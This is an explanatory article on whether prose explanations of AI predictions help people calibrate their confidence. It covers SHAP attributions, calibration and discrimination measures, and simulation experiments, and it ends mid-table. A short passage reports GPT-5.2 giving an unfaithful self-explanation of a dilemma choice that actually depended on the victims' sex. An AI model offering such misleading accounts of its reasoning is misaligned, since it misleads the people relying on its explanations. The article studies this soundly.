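# Natural-language explanations and the calibration of human confidence in AI model predictions

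## Predictions, explanations and the confidence people state

A natural-language explanation is prose that gives reasons for an artificial intelligence (AI) model's prediction. It can come from a person, a fixed template or a language model. Its readers usually judge something, such as what the model will do next or whether it is right this time, and can say how confident they are. Calibration is how closely that stated confidence matches the share of their judgments that are correct. Someone who is 80% sure of each of a hundred judgments is well calibrated if about eighty are right. Researchers have tested whether people are better calibrated with prose explanations than with no explanation, or with explanations in numbers or colours.

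### Predictions and feature attributions

A predictive model takes inputs, called features, and returns an output. The output may be a number (a week's electricity use), a class (whether a student will pass or fail) or, with a language model, a written answer. "Prediction" means any of these outputs, whether or not it is correct, and even when the fact in question is already settled.

The older way to explain a prediction is feature attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as distributing credit or blame for one prediction among the input features, so that each feature gets a number. One of the most widely used methods is SHAP, which comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The calculation starts from a base value, the model's average prediction, which is the best guess for somebody who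 knows none of the features. It then adds the features one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected prediction. The size of the move can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint payoff among players. The contributions always add up:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the prediction for input x, φ₀ is the base value, and φ₁ to φ_M are the contributions of the M features. Lundberg and Lee call this property "local accuracy". The name can mislead because the sum equals the model's output even when that output is far from the truth.

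In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a model of New York apartment prices that adds $350,000 for each bathroom. If the average apartment had 1.5 bathrooms, one with three would have a SHAP value of +$525,000 for bathrooms.

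For more complicated models, attribution scores depend on choices that readers rarely see. The calculation must replace an absent feature, either with values drawn from a reference sample or with an estimate of its probable values given the known features. Sarpong and Commey point out that these two approaches agree only when the features are independent. Different attribution methods also disagree. In a comparison that Sarpong and Commey cite, of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An attribution describes the model and does not show that changing the feature in the world would change the outcome.

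For images, software usually draws the attribution as a heatmap, which colours the regions that influenced the prediction. The viewer has to work out what about those regions mattered.

### Explanations in prose

Most people find raw attributions hard to understand. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a homeowner who sees "lag_1: +0.23" and cannot readily tell that last week's high electricity use is pushing the forecast up. One remedy is to turn the numbers into sentences. Some systems do this by filling in the blanks of a template. More recent ones give a language model the prediction, the feature values and the SHAP values, and ask it to write the explanation.

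*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) separates descriptions, which briefly restate SHAP values, from narratives, which connect them into a coherent account. SHAP values do not contain these connections, so the language model supplies them from its general knowledge. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), David Martens and colleagues found that over 90% of a general audience thought such narratives convincing. In a credit-scoring test, people given the narratives also answered comprehension questions correctly more often than people given SHAP values alone.

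In a self-explanation, a language model answers a question and gives reasons for its answer, either afterwards or as step-by-step reasoning along the way. These reasons do not report a separate calculation of feature contributions, so the reader has no list of numbers to check them against.

### One forecast, shown both ways

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, print a complete case, from a study whose judges were language models standing in for people. The data are the electricity use of one house in Sceaux, near Paris, between December 2006 and November 2010. The forecasting model, a large set of decision trees, predicts each week's use from nine features: use in each of the seven preceding weeks ("lag 1" to "lag 7"), the week of the year and the number of public holidays. For the week of 9 November 2009 it predicted 175.44 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The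 base value was 177.37 kWh, and the SHAP values were these:

| Feature | Value | SHAP value (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Week of the year | 46 | +24.03 |
| Lag 6 | 162.28 kWh | −13.50 |
| Lag 1 | 184.73 kWh | −11.75 |
| Lag 2 | 216.38 kWh | +3.36 |
| Lag 7 | 189.77 kWh | −3.25 |
| Lag 4 | 191.38 kWh | −2.31 |
| Lag 5 | 166.27 kWh | +1.77 |
| Lag 3 | 197.24 kWh | −0.26 |
| Public holidays | 0 | −0.02 |
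| Sum of contributions | | −1.93 |

The identity holds, since 177.37 − 1.93 = 175.44. The forecast was close to the average because a large upward effect from the season and two large downward effects from earlier weeks nearly cancelled out.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then received these values and statistics on the forecasting model's errors, with instructions to help a lay reader understand why the forecasting model had produced the forecast and how much confidence to place in it. It wrote six short bullet points. They give the prediction, the base value, and the three largest contributions with their correct signs and sizes. They attribute the result to seasonal factors that raised the forecast "slightly" and to "decreases in recent usage" that lowered it. They describe the forecasting model as reasonably reliable because it captures about 69% of the variance in weekly use.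 The last bullet point is "You can reasonably trust the prediction; consider a ±25 kWh margin."

The house used 208.20 kWh that week. The forecast was 32.76 kWh (15.7%) too low, and the true value fell outside the margin.

The prose matches the table's figures, but its wording is less precise. "Slightly" is an odd word for the largest of the nine contributions. "Decreases in recent usage" is an interpretation, since the SHAP values show that lag 1 lowered the forecast but not why, and the previous week's 184.73 kWh was above the base value. The margin is the model's root-mean-square error (a measure of its typical error) over 60 test weeks, most of which came after this one, and is not derived from the SHAP values. The same ±25 kWh would apply equally well to any other week, so it does not help the reader tell a good forecast from a bad one.

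One miss does not show that the advice was miscalibrated, because roughly a third of the errors would fall outside such a margin if they followed a bell curve around zero. But "reasonably trust" has no stated probability, so the reader has to supply one.

### Three things to be confident about

The confidence a reader states can refer to different things. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured three of them separately in their first experiment, in which 1,250 people estimated apartment prices. Participants with access to a model first guessed what it would predict for an apartment and rated their confidence in that guess from 1 to 5. They then saw the actual prediction and rated their confidence that the model was right. Finally, they estimated the price themselves and rated their confidence in that estimate.

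The first of these tasks is simulation, in which the correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even if that output is absurd. In the second, the person judges whether the output is true. In the third, the person gives their own answer, which may or may not follow the model's.

A person can be well calibrated about what a model will predict but badly calibrated about whether that prediction is correct. Suppose a participant can see the pricing formula and judges twenty apartments with odd layouts. Each time, she is 95% sure what price the model will give, and she is right nineteen times because she only has to do the sum. She is also 95% sure each time that the model's price is within $100,000 of the sale price, but this is true for only ten apartments. Her confidence about the model's output matches her accuracy, while her confidence in its correctness is 45 percentage points too high.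 If she copies the model's prices as her own answers, she will be just as overconfident in those. A more sceptical participant might lower her estimate for any apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and be well calibrated about her own estimates while having little idea what price the model would give.

The numbers in that example are invented, but the experiment found a similar split between people's ability to predict what a model will do and their ability to recognize when it is wrong. People who saw the formula of a model with only two features were the best at simulating it. But when the model overpriced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula corrected it less than people who could not. A later experiment in the series suggests that the formula's detail had distracted them, since the difference essentially disappeared when people saw a note about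 the unusual layout.

### Confidence, trust and reliance

Studies of explanations often measure trust or reliance, and their results can be mistaken for evidence about calibration. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as behaviour, meaning whether a person accepts the system's advice in a given case. Reliance is appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Overreliance is accepting incorrect advice.

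A user can be well calibrated without relying on a model appropriately, and the reverse is also possible. If a model is right 70% of the time, a user who accepts every prediction and states 70% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated but accepts all of the model's mistakes. Another user might accept every correct prediction and reject every wrong one but never state more than 50% confidence, so her reliance would be faultless and her calibration poor.

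The phrase "trust calibration" adds to the confusion. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), it means that trust and reliance match what the system can actually do, which is close to calibration as defined here. But much of the research measures trust with a single overall rating, which cannot show whether a person was more confident in the right answers than in the wrong ones. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), which studies people who ask language models health questions, uses "decision confidence" differently, to mean how able people feel to tell when relying on the model is appropriate.

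In practice, too, people's stated confidence in a model does not always match how closely they follow its predictions. In the first apartment experiment, people who used the simple, visible model rated their confidence in it a quarter of a point higher on the five-point scale than people who used the complex, hidden model, but they followed its predictions no more closely. The difference in confidence was small, and it was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower apartment prices. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a study of 320 people, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that narratives made participants follow an AI's predictions more often, whether those predictions were right or wrong. Participants' accuracy did not measurably change.

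People's liking for an explanation is even weaker evidence that it helps them judge the AI's advice. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the fat content of meals from photographs, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The explanations either listed the ingredients the AI had recognised or showed four similar meals. Of the 65 participants who saw both types, 65% said they had more trust in the AI that listed ingredients. But when the advice was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals and only 48% of the time with the lists. In a separate experiment, where participants had to predict the AI's decision, most put more trust in the AI that showed similar meals, so which explanation people trust more can depend on the judgment they are making.

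### Faithful and convincing explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the standard terms for two qualities of explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A system that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones will tend to produce plausible text, but the text may not be faithful. The electricity researchers' earlier study suggests that the two qualities can be only loosely connected. Its language-model judges gave an average of 4.28 out of 5 to prose written from SHAP values and 4.24 to prose written with no attributions.

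Researchers disagree about how faithful self-explanations are, partly because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the indirect tests can give different results. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a language model has no access to the process behind its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to be real introspection. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer evidence that this is too pessimistic. They had other language models predict how a model would answer a slightly altered question, with and without its self-explanation of the original answer. Across 18 models, the self-explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, and they helped more than explanations by outside models that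 had given the same answer.

Some explanations were still badly misleading. In a dilemma where going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women, GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped. Between 5% and 15% of each model's explanations led all the predicting models to the wrong answer.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help a reader judge whether the prediction is true. The model's reasons can be bad, and noticing this takes some knowledge of the subject. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical diagnosis explained in technical terms, which a lay reader may find convincing even though a doctor would see the flaw.

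## How calibration is measured for correct and incorrect judgments

All measures of calibration start from a list of judgments, with the confidence a person stated in each and whether it proved correct. Psychologists collected such lists long before anyone studied explanations of AI predictions. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, gives the example of asking people which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal, and then how probable it is that their answer is correct. Researchers studying explanations might ask people whether a forecast will be off by more than 15%. They then compare the lists from people who saw different explanations.

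Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, separate bias, a general tendency to state high or low confidence, from sensitivity (also called discrimination), the ability to tell one's own right answers from one's wrong ones. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* describes studies that only ask people what percentage of their answers were correct. That can reveal bias, but to measure discrimination, researchers need people to state their confidence in each judgment.

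### An invented example

Suppose people make 100 judgments with only SHAP values and another 100 with SHAP values plus a prose explanation. For each judgment, they state a confidence of either 60% or 90%. They get 70 judgments right in each condition. These numbers are invented.

| Condition | Judgments at 60% | Correct at 60% | Judgments at 90% | Correct at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP only | 50 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
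| SHAP plus prose | 20 | 12 | 80 | 58 |

The prose made people surer without making them right more often.

### Is confidence at the right level?

The simplest measure is the difference between average confidence and accuracy:

overconfidence = mean confidence − share correct

With SHAP only, mean confidence is (50 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.90) / 100 = 0.75, so overconfidence is 0.75 − 0.70 = +0.05. With prose, mean confidence is (20 × 0.60 + 80 × 0.90) / 100 = 0.84, and overconfidence is +0.14. A negative result would mean underconfidence.

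When calibration is measured as mean confidence minus accuracy, errors in opposite directions cancel out. A person might report 90% confidence in each of ten judgments and get five right, then report 50% confidence in each of ten more and get nine right. Their mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the measure gives zero, even though their confidence was 40 percentage points too high in the first ten and 40 points too low in the second.

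A calibration curve shows such errors. It groups the judgments by stated confidence and plots the share correct in each group against the group's mean confidence. A perfectly calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts them below it. In the invented example, the point at 60% lies on the diagonal in both conditions, since 30 of 50 judgments were correct with SHAP only and 12 of 20 with prose. The overconfidence is all at 90%, where accuracy is 80% with SHAP only and 72.5% with prose. The curve does not show how many judgments each point represents unless the researchers add the counts. With prose, the point at 60% represents only 20 judgments, so two more correct answers would have raised it to 70%.

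Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use it to compare people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own. They divide the confidence scale into bins of equal width and average the distance from the diagonal, weighting each bin by its share of the judgments:

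ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |conf_k − acc_k|

Here N is the total number of judgments, n_k is the number in bin k, and conf_k and acc_k are the mean confidence and the share correct in that bin. With SHAP only, the result is 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| + 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.80| = 0.05. With prose, it is 0.2 × |0.60 − 0.60| + 0.8 × |0.90 − 0.725| = 0.14. These figures equal the simple differences above because mean confidence is at least as high as the share correct in every bin.

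The vertical bars in the formula remove the sign, so ECE cannot tell overconfidence from underconfidence. The language models that Steyvers and colleagues tested show how much this can hide. ECE for the models' own internal confidence was similar for PaLM 2 (0.154) and GPT-4o (0.141), but PaLM 2 tended to be overconfident and GPT-4o underconfident. The researchers therefore also report an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and multiplies each excess by the confidence:

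OE = Σ (n_k / N) × conf_k × max(0, conf_k − acc_k)

This was 0.098 for PaLM 2 and 0.008 for GPT-4o. In the invented example, it is 0.045 (0.5 × 0.90 × 0.10) for SHAP only and 0.126 (0.8 × 0.90 × 0.175) with prose.

Chance also inflates ECE. Every gap between confidence and accuracy counts as positive, so random deviations in different bins add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated person who gave confidence ratings of 60% and 90% fifty times each would still score about 0.04 on average. The SHAP-only result of 0.05 is therefore hard to distinguish from perfect calibration. The inflation is much larger with less data per bin: a perfectly calibrated person who made four judgments in each of ten bins would score about 0.16.

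### The Brier score

The Brier score works from individual judgments and needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence f and the outcome c, which is 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − c)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the judgment is correct, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. A correct judgment at 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, while a wrong one at 90% scores 0.81. At 60%, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. For SHAP only, the average is (30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 + 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.205. With prose, it is (12 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.36 + 58 × 0.01 + 22 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.232. Someone who said 70% every time would score 0.21, so the people who read prose did worse than if they had given every case the same confidence.

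Fleming and Lau give the standard way of splitting the score into parts:

Brier score = O + C − R

O is the share correct times the share wrong. C is the average squared distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal, and R (resolution) is the variance of accuracy across the confidence levels. In the example, O is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 in both conditions. The prose made the other two terms worse, raising C from 0.005 to 0.0245 and lowering R from 0.01 to 0.0025.

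Without this split, the Brier score is a poor measure of calibration because it also depends on how often people are right. If an explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 90%, O would fall from 0.21 to 0.09, and the score could improve a lot even if calibration did not.

An example from Fleming and Lau shows that a person can have high resolution but poor calibration. She gets 60% of a quiz right, and states 90% confidence for every correct answer and 80% for every wrong one. All her errors can be identified from her ratings, but she is badly calibrated because none of the answers she rated at 80% were right. Her ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.38. Her resolution is already at its maximum under Fleming and Lau's formula, because R depends on the share correct at each confidence level and not on the percentages themselves, although they say that more diverse ratings would have improved it.

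### Does confidence separate right from wrong?

If everyone in the example had reported 70% confidence in every judgment, ECE would have been zero, but their ratings would not have helped identify which judgments to check.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show why discrimination matters in practice. They studied the AI's confidence rather than the person's, and derived conditions in which a less accurate AI that is better at signalling its own errors leads to better joint decisions than a more accurate one. Their experiment matched the theory. In it, 110 people watched noisy animations of coloured dots and judged which colour was most common, using an AI's advice and confidence scores. The less accurate AI's advantage disappears if the person is only guessing, because the person should then always follow the AI.

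One way to measure discrimination is to compare mean confidence in correct and incorrect judgments. With SHAP only, the mean is (30 × 0.60 + 40 × 0.90) / 70 = 0.77 for correct judgments and (20 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.90) / 30 = 0.70 for incorrect ones. With prose, the means are (12 × 0.60 + 58 × 0.90) / 70 = 0.85 and (8 × 0.60 + 22 × 0.90) / 30 = 0.82. Prose raised mean confidence more for incorrect judgments than for correct ones, so the difference shrank from 0.07 to 0.03.

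Anything that raises confidence across the board will raise it for correct judgments, so the first half of that result doesn't show that prose makes people more confident specifically when they are right. The two means are also weak measures of calibration. A perfectly calibrated person who says 80% every time will have a mean confidence of 0.80 in her wrong answers, so a mean of 0.82 in wrong answers does not necessarily indicate poor calibration.

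The area under the curve (AUC) compares judgments in pairs. Take one correct judgment and one wrong judgment at random: AUC is the probability that the correct one has the higher confidence. It is 1 if every correct judgment has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness. Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, give the usual formula, in which a tie counts as half:

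AUC = (concordant pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A pair is concordant if the correct judgment has the higher confidence and discordant if the wrong one does. Somers' D uses the same counts but subtracts the discordant pairs:

D = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs = 2 × AUC − 1

D runs from −1 to 1, with zero for no relationship. In both conditions of the example, there are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs:

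| | SHAP only | SHAP plus prose |
|---|---|---|
| Concordant (correct at 90%, wrong at 60%) | 40 × 20 = 800 | 58 × 8 = 464 |
| Discordant (correct at 60%, wrong at 90%) | 30 × 10 = 300 | 12 × 22 = 264 |
| Tied | 1,000 | 1,372 |
| AUC | 1,300 / 2,100 = 0.62 | 1,150 / 2,100 = 0.55 |
| Somers' D | 500 / 2,100 = 0.24 | 200 / 2,100 = 0.10 |

The "curve" in the name is a graph called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). For each confidence threshold, it plots the share of correct judgments above the threshold against the share of wrong judgments above it. With only two confidence levels, there is a single threshold. With SHAP alone, 57% of the correct judgments and 33% of the wrong ones are at 90% confidence. With prose, the shares are closer together, at 83% and 73%.

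Li and Steyvers warn that the AUC used for confidence differs from the one machine-learning papers usually report. For a model that predicts whether students will pass or fail, the confidence AUC measures whether correct predictions, of passing or failing, had higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual AUC measures whether students who passed had higher predicted chances of passing than students who failed.

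AUC and D use only the order of the confidence statements. Gneiting and Walz point out that any transformation that keeps the order leaves AUC unchanged. If everyone in the example had said 98% instead of 60% and 99% instead of 90%, overconfidence would have been far worse, but AUC would have been the same. So neither AUC nor D can show on its own that calibration improved.

Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. Someone who knew that the prose readers' "90%" meant 72.5% could relabel those statements and remove the calibration error in these data. But D would stay at 0.10, because relabelling adds no information about which judgments were wrong. Li and Steyvers similarly note that AI developers can often correct a model's calibration after training but usually have to change the model or its training to improve discrimination.

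### Regression and meta-d′

A regression can test whether the relationship between confidence and correctness differs between conditions. In its simplest form it is:

log-odds of being correct = β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × prose + β₃ × (confidence × prose)

"Prose" is 1 for judgments made with a prose explanation and 0 for the others. β₁ measures how steeply the odds of being correct rise with confidence without prose, and the interaction term β₃ measures how much prose changes that slope. Lukassen and colleagues used a regression of this kind for their electricity forecasts. They added terms for the judging language model and for each forecast week, since judgments about the same week are not independent.

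In the invented example, the odds of being correct with SHAP alone rise from 30:20 at 60% confidence to 40:10 at 90%, a factor of 2.67. With prose, they rise from 12:8 to 58:22, a factor of 1.76. The slope is therefore flatter with prose, and β₃ is −0.42 for the step from 60% to 90%. Its standard error is 0.69, so the p-value is about 0.55 even if all 200 judgments are independent. With 100 judgments per condition, the fall in D from 0.24 to 0.10 could easily be due to chance. The same difference would need about eleven times as many judgments to reach the usual 5% threshold.

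The interaction measures only the difference in slope between groups, and two groups can have the same slope even if one is 30 points too confident throughout. Entering confidence as log-odds helps because perfect calibration then means a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. In the example, the slopes would be 0.55 for SHAP only and 0.31 with prose.

Lukassen and colleagues also ran the reverse regression, with confidence as the outcome and correctness, condition and their interaction as predictors. If correct judgments are coded 1 and wrong ones 0, the coefficient for condition gives the change in confidence among wrong judgments, and the interaction gives the additional change among correct ones. The interaction is therefore zero when confidence in wrong judgments rises by the same amount as confidence in correct ones.

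All the discrimination measures described so far tend to improve when people find the task easier. Psychologists developed meta-d′ to deal with this. An older measure, d′, measures how well a person can tell two kinds of stimulus apart, relative to the noise in her perception. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the person's observed confidence ratings if she used all her information to make them. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives a measure of efficiency. Fleming and Lau explain that a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available for the decision was lost when she rated her confidence.

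Dividing meta-d′ by d′ mostly removes the effect of task difficulty. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large sets of judgments about simple images. AUC, meta-d′ and the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers all rose strongly as the task became easier. Meta-d′ differed by about 2.5 standard deviations between the hardest and easiest conditions, and dividing by d′ reduced this difference to less than 0.2 in the opposite direction. But the ratio becomes unstable when accuracy is low, and the method is designed for tasks with two choices. Many experiments on explanations use harder questions, with four options or an open answer, so AUC is often more practical. Because AUC rises as the task gets easier, researchers who use it should check whether the explanation also changed accuracy.

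### Ratings are not probabilities

In many studies, participants rate their confidence from 1 to 5 instead of giving a percentage. Fleming and Lau observe that a rating of "4" means little outside its experiment, whereas a stated probability of 0.7 has a definite meaning that researchers can check against the proportion of judgments that were correct.

A 1-to-5 rating scale cannot be used to measure overconfidence in the strict sense, because nobody knows what accuracy a 4 implies. Converting ratings to percentages doesn't solve this, since a 4 could be 80% (four-fifths of 5) or 75% (three-quarters of the way from 1 to 5). If an explanation raises the average rating from 3.5 to 4 without changing accuracy, people have become more confident, but they may also be better calibrated if they were underconfident before. Ratings can support claims about discrimination, which depends only on their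 order.

### Tied ratings

Short scales also produce many ties. In one condition of the experiments by Lukassen and colleagues, language models standing in for people gave 224 of 240 judgments a rating of 4. The accuracy at each rating implies that about 87% of the pairs of one correct and one wrong judgment were tied. With that many ties, D had to fall between −0.13 and 0.13, regardless of what information the judges had.

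The AUC then depends more on how the analyst treats ties than on the data. If ties count as half, AUC in that condition is 0.50, which correctly indicates no discrimination. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives ties no credit. This makes little difference if people use the whole percentage scale, but here it would give an AUC of 0.06, as if high confidence were a strong sign of error. In the invented example, the same formula would give 0.38 for SHAP only and 0.22 with prose, although confidence was higher for correct judgments in both. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (2019) also warns that AUC, depending on how it is defined, can mislead when the predictor takes only a few values.

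A change in how people use the confidence scale can look like a change in what they know, even when analysts count ties as half. When Rahnev recoded real ratings to imitate a general tendency towards high confidence, AUC rose by about half a standard deviation on average from the low-confidence version to the high-confidence one, although Fleming and Lau describe AUC as theoretically unaffected by such a tendency. Crowding at one end of the scale can also create ties, which pull AUC and D towards "no discrimination". This accounts for part of the fall in D in the invented example, where prose increased the number of ties from 1,000 to 1,372. Some loss of discrimination remains when ties are left out, since the correct judgment has the higher confidence in 73% of the remaining pairs for SHAP only and 64% with prose.

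### When the explanation changes who is right

Natural-language explanations can change which questions people get right, so mean confidence in correct judgments can differ between conditions even when confidence on each question does not. Suppose that, without explanations, people answer 60 easy questions correctly at 90% confidence and 40 hard ones incorrectly at 60%. With explanations, they also get 20 of the hard questions right, but their confidence on every question stays the same. Mean confidence in correct answers falls from 0.90 to (60 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.60) / 80 = 0.825, which could be misread as evidence that explanations made people less sure when they were right.

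The problem does not arise in experiments like those of Steyvers and colleagues, where people state the probability that a model's answer is correct. Whether the answer is correct depends on the model, not on which explanation people see. Here, 20% confidence in a wrong answer reflects good judgment rather than hesitation.

When people give their own answers, researchers can instead separate the cases where the AI's advice was right from those where it was wrong. This division is also fixed in advance, but researchers can use it to test something slightly different, whether people became more confident when following the advice was a mistake.

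### Pooling people, and counting errors

Researchers often pool participants' judgments because each participant made only a few. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, each person judged 40 answers. The researchers calculated each person's AUC, which measures how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones, and then averaged the results. There were too few judgments per person to calculate ECE the same way, so the researchers calculated it from everyone's judgments combined, and the ECE results describe only the group.

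Pooling judgments across people can make them look better calibrated than they are. If two people always report 70% confidence, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, their pooled data show perfect calibration, even though each person's confidence is off by 20 percentage points.

Pooling judgments across people can also create the appearance of discrimination. Suppose one person makes 100 judgments, always says 90% and is right 90 times, while another makes 100, always says 50% and is right 50 times. Neither can tell her own right answers from her wrong ones, so each has a D of zero. Their pooled judgments have a D of 0.48 because the more accurate person is also more confident. An explanation that made differences between people more visible could raise the pooled figure without helping anyone spot an error.

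Separate scores for each person avoid this but are noisy. Rahnev calculated each measure once from odd-numbered trials and once from even-numbered trials. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of only 0.42 with samples of 50 judgments, and 0.86 with samples of 100. Rahnev recommends at least 100 judgments per person, and 400 for studies of how people differ. An average over many participants can be informative even when the individual scores are not. When data are sparse, a regression that allows for differences between people uses them better than pooling everyone's judgments or scoring each person separately.

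The number of wrong judgments matters as much as the total. In one condition of the experiments by Lukassen and colleagues, only four of the 240 judgments were wrong. Somers' D was 0.744, which would normally indicate excellent discrimination, but each wrong judgment accounts for a quarter of that result, so a one-point change in a single rating could have moved D by about 0.25. All four wrong judgments also came from the same language model.

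### What a study must report

To judge a claim that an explanation improved calibration, readers need the following:

- What people were judging (the model's output, whether it was true, or their own answer), and their confidence in each judgment as a probability.
- The number of correct and wrong judgments at each confidence level in each condition. Readers can calculate every pooled measure from this table, and can see at once if a result rests on a handful of errors.
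- Accuracy in each condition, on the same or randomly assigned questions, so that a gain in accuracy does not pass for a gain in calibration.
- A measure of calibration that shows its direction, together with AUC or Somers' D and the rule for ties. A warning that lowers everyone's confidence can reduce overconfidence without helping anyone to tell good predictions from bad ones.
- The difference between the conditions, with an interval that allows for repeated judgments by the same people and about the same questions. A significant link between confidence and correctness in one condition but not in the other does not show that the two conditions differ.

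The comparison condition also limits the conclusion. If people who saw SHAP values plus prose were better calibrated than people who saw no explanation, the SHAP values alone may have caused the improvement. A study that collected only 1-to-5 confidence ratings can show at most that confidence became a better or worse guide to which judgments were correct.

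## Experiments in which people predict the model's output

Researchers use two kinds of simulation task. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. Hase and Bansal (2020) gave people both tasks in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In one counterfactual example, a model had classified the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as a positive review, and participants had to predict how it would classify "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The model classified the changed sentence as negative, and only 7 of 13 answers were correct, even with explanations.

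Both tasks test how well people understand the model, because the right answer is the model's output even when that output is wrong. But knowledge of the subject can still inflate the score. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows nothing about it but can tell a positive review from a negative one will predict about 90% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal removed this advantage by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions, so always giving the true label would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, each change had an even chance of leaving the model's output the same, so always repeating the original output would also score about 50%.

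An explanation can also reveal the output that people are asked to predict. LIME, one of the feature-attribution methods Hase and Bansal tested, displays the model's predicted probability, so in the forward test they explained one set of examples and tested people on another. Counterfactual simulation largely avoids this problem because the explanation concerns the original input, whose output people already know.

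The before-and-after design comes from the same study, in which participants predicted a set of outputs without explanations and then predicted them again with the help of explanations. Thirty-two students gave more than 2,100 responses about film reviews and income records. Only two of the five explanation methods produced clear gains. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points, and comparisons with similar known cases raised it by 10 points in the counterfactual tests. The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but these ratings did not reliably predict whether they would answer correctly. Hase and Bansal did not ask the students how confident they were in their predictions.

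### Predicting GPT-4 from its self-explanations

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, applied the before-and-after design to prose explanations and asked participants about their confidence. They took 50 items from StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions that depend on unstated facts, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" GPT-4 answered each question and explained its answer, either by reasoning step by step beforehand or by justifying it afterwards. Each question had seven changed versions, and participants predicted GPT-4's answers to those.

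The participants were 28 university students who volunteered. Eighteen described themselves as very frequent users of language models, but only two knew the research on explanations in depth. In the first phase, they saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and the changed question. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted whether GPT-4 would answer "yes" or "no" to the changed question, and wrote a short reason. In the second phase, they did the same but also saw GPT-4's explanation. They were told to predict the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

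One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no. In the changed question, the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of standard pins. GPT-4's explanation had mentioned shape and weight, which suggests that its answer would change. But the explanation had also mentioned that Oscars are awards and that the game would damage them, which suggests that its answer would stay the same.

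Mean confidence rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them. On the labels of the scale, that is a move from just above "moderately confident" to between "confident" and "very confident". Accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634. The figures for each type of change come from 100 predictions per phase:

| How the question changed | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Difference |
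|---|---|---|---|
| New question by GPT-3.5 | 0.560 | 0.540 | −0.020 |
| New question by GPT-4 | 0.460 | 0.470 | +0.010 |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.000 |
| An "if" clause reverses an assumption | 0.360 | 0.400 | +0.040 |
| Supporting facts added | 0.760 | 0.820 | +0.060 |
| Key term replaced by a synonym or broader term | 0.760 | 0.800 | +0.040 |
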